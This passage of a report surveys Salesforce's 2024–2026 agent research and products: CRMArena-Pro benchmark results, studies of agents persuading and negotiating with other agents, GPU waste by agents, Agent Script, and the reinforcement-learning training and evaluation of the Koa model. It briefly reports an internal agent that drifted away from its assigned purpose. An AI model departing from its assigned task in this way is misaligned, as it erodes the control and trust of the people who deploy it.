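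Most of its advantage over larger models came from database tasks, where it scored 73% on both companies. On business-to-business policy compliance it scored 27.3%, below even GPT-4o mini's 33.8%. Lai and colleagues trained it on the original CRMArena, so its training had covered some of the kinds of question in the test, but not the test records. These results suggest that training a small model for this work can make up for its size on database queries, but not on checking company rules.

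Nobody seems to have published a CRMArena-Pro score for a 2026 model, and Salesforce does not appear to have published an attempt to raise the scores. The nine models originally tested did not include an xLAM, so the results don't show whether Salesforce's training helps with the kind of records Salesforce handles. *Salesforce Koa* (2026), which introduces the company's newer model for agents, names three enterprise benchmarks, none of which is CRMArena-Pro.

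Recent agents are surely better than those of early 2025, but their scores on other benchmarks depend too much on the choice of tasks to show how well they would do on CRMArena-Pro. Banerjee and colleagues report that sixteen systems completed between 64% and 84% of the tasks in their benchmark. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, a separate test of business operations, the best result in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* is 51.1%, by Claude Fable 5.

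### Agents that persuade other agents

The simulated users in CRMArena-Pro want the agent to succeed, but an agent buying a car from a dealer's agent cannot assume the same of its counterpart. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, December 2026) summarises three of the laboratory's studies of such encounters for business readers, and sometimes makes stronger claims than the underlying papers support.

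*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each simulation placed copies of one model in a social network of 18 to 42 members for ten rounds. One member, the persuader, argued for a statement about public policy. In half the simulations, a second persuader argued against it. After every round, the other agents answered a seven-point question about the statement. If the model gave option $k$ a probability of $p_k$, the agent's stance was

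$$b = \sum_{k=1}^{7} p_k \, \frac{k-1}{6},$$

which runs from 0 (full disagreement) to 1 (full agreement).

With one persuader, 69% to 83% of the agents in the sparser networks moved towards the persuader by at least 0.10, compared with 22% to 52% in the densest network. With two persuaders, 57.8% of the GPT-4o agents started out neutral and then swung back and forth, about three times the share with one persuader. Venkit and colleagues describe this as polarisation and say that the second persuader did not create balance. In one sense it did, because the average final stance stayed much closer to the model's default view than it did with one persuader.

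They also warn that persuaded agents pass the argument on. Agents did repeat what they had read, but the evidence that this changed other agents' stances is mixed. The researchers estimated how much an agent's stance changed with each additional message it saw. With one persuader, the estimates were close to zero for both the persuader's own messages and relayed ones, yet most agents in the sparser networks had changed their stance, so the cause is unclear. With two persuaders, direct messages were clearly associated with stance changes in all four models. Relayed messages from the opposing side were too, though usually less strongly.

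Only 0.18% of the agents' messages openly reversed a stance, though another 12.4% softened one. A company that reads only its agents' messages could miss a change in their positions. The size of this risk in commerce is uncertain, because these agents discussed public policy, used no outside tools and bought nothing.

The second study in the summary does concern sales. A seller's agent tried to talk a buyer's agent out of its preferred product, such as from a BMW to a Tesla, in 450 scenarios that also included misinformation. The buyers were six vision-language models, which Venkit and colleagues do not name. Adding images made the commercial pitches about 17% more persuasive than text alone. In the misinformation scenarios, a written description of a misleading image made the models more cautious, but the image itself made them easier to sway, a weakness that text-only safety tests would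 miss.

### Agents that negotiate a car sale

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two agents bargain over ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Both agents ran on Qwen3-235B, and the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. Each agent $i$ had private weights $\theta_i$ for the terms and valued a contract $x$ at $U_i(x) = \theta_i^\top \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ describes the contract in numbers. The researchers rescaled this value so that the agent would walk away at 0 and its ideal deal scored 1.

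Some agents also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. With 100 negotiations in each condition, Qwen3 produced these results:

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's value | Seller's value | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The buyer's gain is well outside the statistical noise, but the seller's loss is less certain. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 22%, though the size of that rise is also uncertain. When a second experiment repeated the set-up with neither side informed, only 5% of negotiations ended without a deal, which would make the rise 17 points instead of nine.

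The agents' written reasoning shows that they understood the other side. By the middle of a negotiation, over 70% of an informed buyer's statements about the seller's main priorities were correct. But the agents failed to use this knowledge in bargaining. Sellers often gave up the car model or interior they preferred, yet the final price differed by less than $1,000 from the price in deals where the buyer gave way. The first price either side named predicted the final price far better than how much the two sides cared about price did.

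Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent to state what it would give and what it wanted in return before every offer. The deals became no more efficient, and among informed agents the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%. A company could not fix this weakness with a simple template. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 were no longer recent by the end of 2026, so it is unknown whether newer models still have the weakness.

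### How agents spend a company's resources

*ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026), the laboratory's study of spending, gave agents a research question and a set of GPUs, the expensive chips that run AI experiments. It tested eight current models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. A program simulated the GPUs by replaying the timing and results of recorded experiments, so the right answer was known and only the time to reach it varied.

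In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 had to decide which of nine training methods to adopt. It was clear within half an hour that eight of them could not meet the stated criteria, but Opus ran all 50 experiments to the end. It reached the right answer in 19 hours, compared with four hours for a careful schedule. The run cost about $2 in model use and $520 in GPU time. The GPUs were busy 93% of the time, so checking only for idle machines would not have revealed the problem.

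Across nine tasks, 52% of GPU time went to work the answer required, 22% to unneeded work, and the GPUs sat idle for the other 26%. Telling Claude Haiku and Sonnet to keep every GPU busy raised their share of unneeded work from 21% to 26%.

These percentages do not show how wasteful agents usually are, because Pakhomov and colleagues screened 28 realistic tasks and kept nine in which waste persisted. The company's own summary, *The AI Bill You're Not Watching* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026), omits this caution. It tells businesses to expect the same result from any off-the-shelf agent, and says that agents often took more than twice the GPU time a careful engineer needed. In the paper, about a quarter of the runs took at least twice as long as the comparison schedule. The researchers had computed or written that schedule themselves, usually with job lengths that the agents did not know. None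 of the tasks involved customer records.

The remedy was to divide the work between the model and an ordinary program. The agent first writes a plan that states what each experiment is for and which early results would make others unnecessary. The program then starts and stops the experiments and calls the agent only when a result needs judgement. This division removed about 90% of the excess time for the three Claude models, 63% for GPT-6 Astra and 48% for GPT-6.1 Sol. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the small Claude Haiku with this program beat the much larger Opus without it on seven of eight tasks. However, the researchers had tuned the program on the same tasks they used to test it.

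## From research to Agentforce: scripts, simulation and the Koa model, 2024 to 2026

Salesforce sells agents to businesses through Agentforce, a platform that went on sale in September 2024. A customer chooses which records an agent can read, which functions it can call and which company rules it must follow. Businesses can also buy finished agents. *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats* (Rijo, 2026) describes seven that Salesforce announced in September 2026, for jobs such as customer service, IT requests and answering sales enquiries. One of them, a sales agent named Hunter, keeps a plan in memory and works on it for weeks. It was due to stay in a pilot until November. Two others, Fin and Piper, came from companies Salesforce had bought.

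Salesforce has changed what the Agentforce name covers over time. It announced a broader suite, Agentforce 360, in October 2025. In September 2026 it removed "Agentforce" from the names of its top products, and its sales software became Sales Cloud again (Dina, 2026, *Salesforce drops ‘Agentforce’ from product names*).

### Which models run in Agentforce

Agentforce uses models from several companies, and the best-documented is Anthropic's Claude. In August 2026, Salesforce (2026) announced a partnership with Anthropic under the name Claudeforce. Salesforce said Claude is the default model in Agentforce Vibes and Agentforce Coworker. It is also one of the models available to the Atlas Reasoning Engine, which works out what an agent should do, and to customers who build their own agents.

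There is less evidence for other models. Salesforce offers Nemotron 3 Nano, an open model from the chip maker Nvidia, and promotes it to regulated businesses that want to run a model on their own premises, but gives no figures on how many customers have chosen it. TechStory describes Agentforce as built on several companies' models, including OpenAI's, but does not specify which features use them. Salesforce also acquired a specialised model, Apex, when it bought the customer-service company Fin for about $3.6 billion. Salesforce (2026) claims that Apex resolves more customer queries than the leading general models.

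Some partnerships instead let customers use Salesforce from inside another company's agent. Claudeforce began with a plugin that lets sales staff read and change Salesforce records from inside Claude, using 37 prebuilt skills. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* that a similar plugin for ChatGPT followed in December. Salesforce's permissions and workflows still apply in both, so the company can sell its record-keeping and rules to customers who prefer another company's agent.

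xLAM's role in Agentforce is the hardest to establish. Salesforce said in 2024 that xLAM powered the platform, but it does not seem to have named any feature that runs on xLAM. When it announced the second xLAM family in 2025, the company said only that most of the research announced that day would power future versions of Agentforce, according to VentureBeat. In 2026, it trained a new model for agents, starting from one of Nvidia's models.

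### "Jagged intelligence" and testing in simulation

In the 2025 announcement, Savarese, the chief scientist, also said that models that do well on standard tests often fail to do the same task reliably when a business needs it. Salesforce calls this gap "jagged intelligence". To measure it, the laboratory released SIMPLE, a set of 225 easy reasoning questions.

The term covers two faults. A model may fail at an easy task although it can do harder ones, which SIMPLE tests for. It may also get the same task right on one run and wrong on the next, which τ-bench measures with pass^k. The second fault is worse for a business, because a manager can keep an agent away from a task it always fails but cannot know in advance which of a thousand refunds it will get wrong.

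One remedy is to find failures before customers do. Salesforce compares testing an agent in simulation to training a pilot in a flight simulator, and offers CRMArena-Pro for this purpose. It also introduced the Agentic Benchmark for CRM, which rates agents on accuracy, cost, speed, safety and environmental impact. Two further tests, MCP-Eval and MCP-Universe, evaluate agents that use external software through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools. MCP-Eval generates its tasks automatically, while MCP-Universe uses harder, realistic tasks and checks the results by running them. The laboratory found that most leading models lost track of long inputs and adapted poorly to unfamiliar tools.

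Simulation is a sensible precaution, but Salesforce has given no before-and-after figures for an agent it improved this way. A simulated company also contains only the problems its designers thought of or its language models generated.

### Agent Script

At the end of 2025, The Information reported that Salesforce executives trusted language models less than before and were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on the models. According to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*, Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice-president of product marketing, blamed the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions.

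Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that the company had not lost trust in the models but wanted more control over agents. He acknowledged that models reason less consistently as a process becomes more complex, and said that 90% consistency is not acceptable in finance or health care. Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up* (2025) called fixed rules "a step forward" for AI. Its *The “Intern” in the Machine* describes one of the company's own agents, which was supposed to quiz sales staff on new products but gradually drifted away from that purpose.

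The company's answer is Agent Script, a language for writing down how an agent should work. Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* (2025) covered its presentation in October 2025, and Salesforce has since made the language open source. Salesforce advises developers to use ordinary program logic for routing, validation, formatting and permissions, and the language model for conversation, ambiguous requests and decisions that need judgement.

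Suppose a shop writes a script for returns. A customer types "these boots pinch and I want my money back", and the model identifies this as a return request. The script then makes the agent ask for the order number. A program checks the purchase date and makes the refund function available only if the order is recent enough. The model writes the messages, but it cannot skip the check.

Scripting some of an agent's decisions could help because errors compound. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, has put the accuracy of its agents at about 93%, according to Morgan. If a model made ten decisions in a row, each with an independent 93% chance of being right, it would get all ten right only 48% of the time. If a script made six of those decisions without error, the figure would rise to 75%. Real errors are not independent, and Benioff's figure may not refer to single decisions, but reliable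 scripts should still reduce failures.

A script could also prevent some of the failures in CRMArena-Pro, where agents often acted before they had all the information they needed. It helps less when the model misunderstands the request at the start. If the model mistakes a return for an exchange, the script will carry out every step of the wrong procedure.

### How Salesforce trained Koa

Working with Nvidia, Salesforce then used these scripts to train Koa, a version of Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron-3-Super with 120 billion parameters. Salesforce's researchers introduced the model in *Salesforce Koa* in October 2026. They describe it as deployed in production but don't name the products that use it.

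Training starts with an Agent Script specification, which sets out how to route a request, which specialised agents can receive it, and what functions and instructions each agent has. A program converts the specification into a workflow graph, which records the arguments each function takes, the data it changes, and the conditions for moving to another agent or stopping. The program can then use the graph to build a working simulation of the business.

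The pipeline next creates simulated customers, each with a scenario that determines what they need and a persona that determines how they behave. It turns each customer's needs into a numbered list of sub-questions. Some conversations start with the first message and others partway through, so that Koa trains on decisions at different stages.

During each conversation, a second model plays everyone else. This is a smaller Nemotron with about 30 billion parameters, which training leaves unchanged. It writes the customer's messages, makes up the results of function calls where no real software exists, and finally judges which sub-questions Koa resolved. The reward is

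$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if Koa made the same call twice in a row,} \\[4pt] \dfrac{\text{sub-questions resolved}}{\text{all sub-questions}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a customer wants to know where an order is, change its delivery address, check on a refund and find out the shop's opening hours. If Koa resolves three of the four, the reward is 0.75. If it also sends the same order look-up twice in a row, the reward is zero. The judge is instructed to count an answer about the customer's own data only if a successful function call supports it, so Koa gets no credit for guessing where the order is. It may give general facts without a call.

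The reinforcement-learning method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same conversation. Suppose four attempts earn 0.75, 1, 0.5 and 0. The first is 0.25 above the average of the other three, so training makes its outputs more likely. The last is 0.75 below the average of the others, so its outputs become less likely. The method also scales these differences by how widely the other attempts' rewards vary. If all the attempts earn the same reward, the pipeline discards the group because there is nothing to learn from it.

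Koa went through two rounds of this training. The first used invented businesses in customer support, health-care administration and property, plus an office simulation in which a program checked the final state of the data. The second used specifications from Salesforce's own production agents, though the conversations were still synthetic. The researchers then compressed the model by storing its numbers in an 8-bit format, which makes it cheaper to run.

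The laboratory's older methods played a small part. The researchers first tried supervised fine-tuning on conversations from a pipeline built on APIGen and APIGen-MT. This barely changed the score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, which went from 54.1% to 53.3%, while the first round of reinforcement learning raised it to 59.5%, so they chose reinforcement learning. The comparison put fine-tuning at a disadvantage, because they had set an extremely low learning rate to avoid damaging the model. On τ²-bench, fine-tuning scored slightly higher than reinforcement learning, at 70.0% against 69.4%.

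### What the training added

The main test of Koa is CRMAgentBench, which has 97 tasks for five kinds of agent, including customer service, field service and marketing. A language model plays the customer, and the agent's calls read and change a shared database. A task counts as solved only if the agent does nothing forbidden and passes every check on its actions, their arguments, the final data and its replies. These checks are fixed in advance, so the score does not depend on the model that judged Koa in training.

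The researchers also used two private sets of function calls, one labelled by people and one synthetic, and the public tests. These were the results for the compressed version of Koa:

| Test | Koa | Nemotron base | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRMAgentBench, tasks solved | 87% | 79% | 82% | 91% |
| Human-labelled calls, fully correct | 84.8% | 81.9% | 78.2% | 78.8% |
| Synthetic calls, fully correct | 84.7% | 84.6% | 89.7% | 90.2% |
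| τ²-bench, average | 69.3% | 68.6% | 54.5% | 84.0% |
| BFCL, overall | 63.9% | 64.7% | 54.0% | 67.6% |
| BFCL, recognising that no function fits | 63.8% | 71.7% | 86.5% | 85.4% |

Koa's eight-point gain over its base model on CRMAgentBench amounts to only seven tasks, since 87% of the 97 tasks means 84 solved and 79% means 77. Koa solved four more tasks than GPT-4.1 and four fewer than GPT-5.5. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Four of the seven extra tasks were in field service, and there was no gain in customer service or sales development.

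The human-labelled calls are the only test on which Koa beat every other model, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 84.2%. But the untrained Nemotron was already ahead of GPT-5.5 on this test, so about half of Koa's lead over GPT-5.5 came from Nvidia's work. The second round of training, on Salesforce's own specifications, raised the score from 82.5% to 84.2%. The published figures fit a set of about 350 calls, so that gain would be six calls.

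Compression stores a model's numbers less precisely and should not make it better, so any gain afterwards is a rough guide to how much these scores move by chance. After compression, Koa's accuracy in choosing the right function rose from 94.8% to 96.6% on the same calls, as large a gain as the one from the second round of training. On an internal test of single-turn CRM requests, function-call accuracy rose by more than six points after compression. It is therefore hard to be confident that training on Salesforce's specifications improved the model's calls, and on the synthetic set that training made no difference.

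The loss on BFCL is larger. Koa was less likely than its base model to recognise when no function fitted a request. This matters in customer service, where an unnecessary call can change a real record. The researchers suggest that the reward shaped shifts like this because it favours acting through functions. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the first round used the same kind of reward and left the score at 71.7%. The score fell in the second round, perhaps because that round's scenarios nearly always had a function that fitted. APIGen's data had included many requests without one.

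Because one helper model acts as customer, software and judge, it could generate an implausible order record and then accept an answer based on it, giving Koa the full reward for learning something false. The helper is a quarter of Koa's size, so it may miss mistakes that a stronger judge would catch. The fixed checks in CRMAgentBench would reveal serious damage of this kind and have found none, but 97 tasks are too few to rule out smaller problems.

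Koa does not lead the field. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both solved 91% of CRMAgentBench, and on τ²-bench's telecom tasks GPT-5.5 scored 95.8% to Koa's 59.2%. The comparison omits newer general models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A business could still prefer Koa for its price or because Salesforce controls the weights. The researchers mention both advantages but publish no costs or response times, so a buyer cannot weigh the lost accuracy against any savings.

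### Use by customers

By Salesforce's own count, use of its agents and AI features is rising quickly. They handled 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter it reported on 2 December 2026, compared with 4 billion on a restated measure for an earlier period, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). A year earlier, Salesforce (2025) reported a total of 3.2 trillion tokens, the pieces of text that models process. Because the unit changed, we can't calculate growth over the year.

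Customer Experience Dive reports that, in another set of Salesforce usage data, the average number of agents per organisation nearly tripled between February 2025 and April 2026. Actions per account grew by 31% a month, which compounds to roughly fiftyfold over the period. The starting point was probably very low, because Agentforce was only five months old then.

Agentforce's annual recurring revenue reached $1.2 billion at the end of April 2026, up 205% in a year, according to Brandsit's *Agentforce is growing in Salesforce’s results, but not among its partners*. That is less than 3% of Salesforce's total revenue at its latest quarterly rate. Salesforce gave no separate figure for Agentforce in its December results, although it had published one in each of the previous four quarters, according to *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026).

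Outside surveys are less encouraging. In August 2026 the investment bank TD Cowen asked Salesforce's partners, the firms that help customers install its software, about demand. None named Agentforce as a driver of recent bookings, according to Semjonova, in *Salesforce Partners Are Not Seeing Agentforce ROI*. A third had begun to see purchases and trials, and 56% expected interest once the product had matured. Another bank, KeyBanc, found that many deployments were still proofs of concept. MarTech's *Salesforce’s woes underline marketing’s agentic AI problems* attributes this partly to customers' disorganised data. Salesforce Ben reported that Salesforce responded to KeyBanc's findings by calling Agentforce the fastest-growing product in its history.

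Both accounts can be true, because thousands of companies running small trials would produce fast growth in tasks and revenue without giving partners much installation work. Task counts also don't measure whether the agent did the job properly, and Benioff's 93% figure came without a published method.

Account Matching, a tool that the laboratory and the product teams built by fine-tuning language models, finds duplicate customer records. Salesforce says one customer used it to unify more than a million accounts in the first month, with a 95% match rate, and passed the hardest 5% of cases to people.
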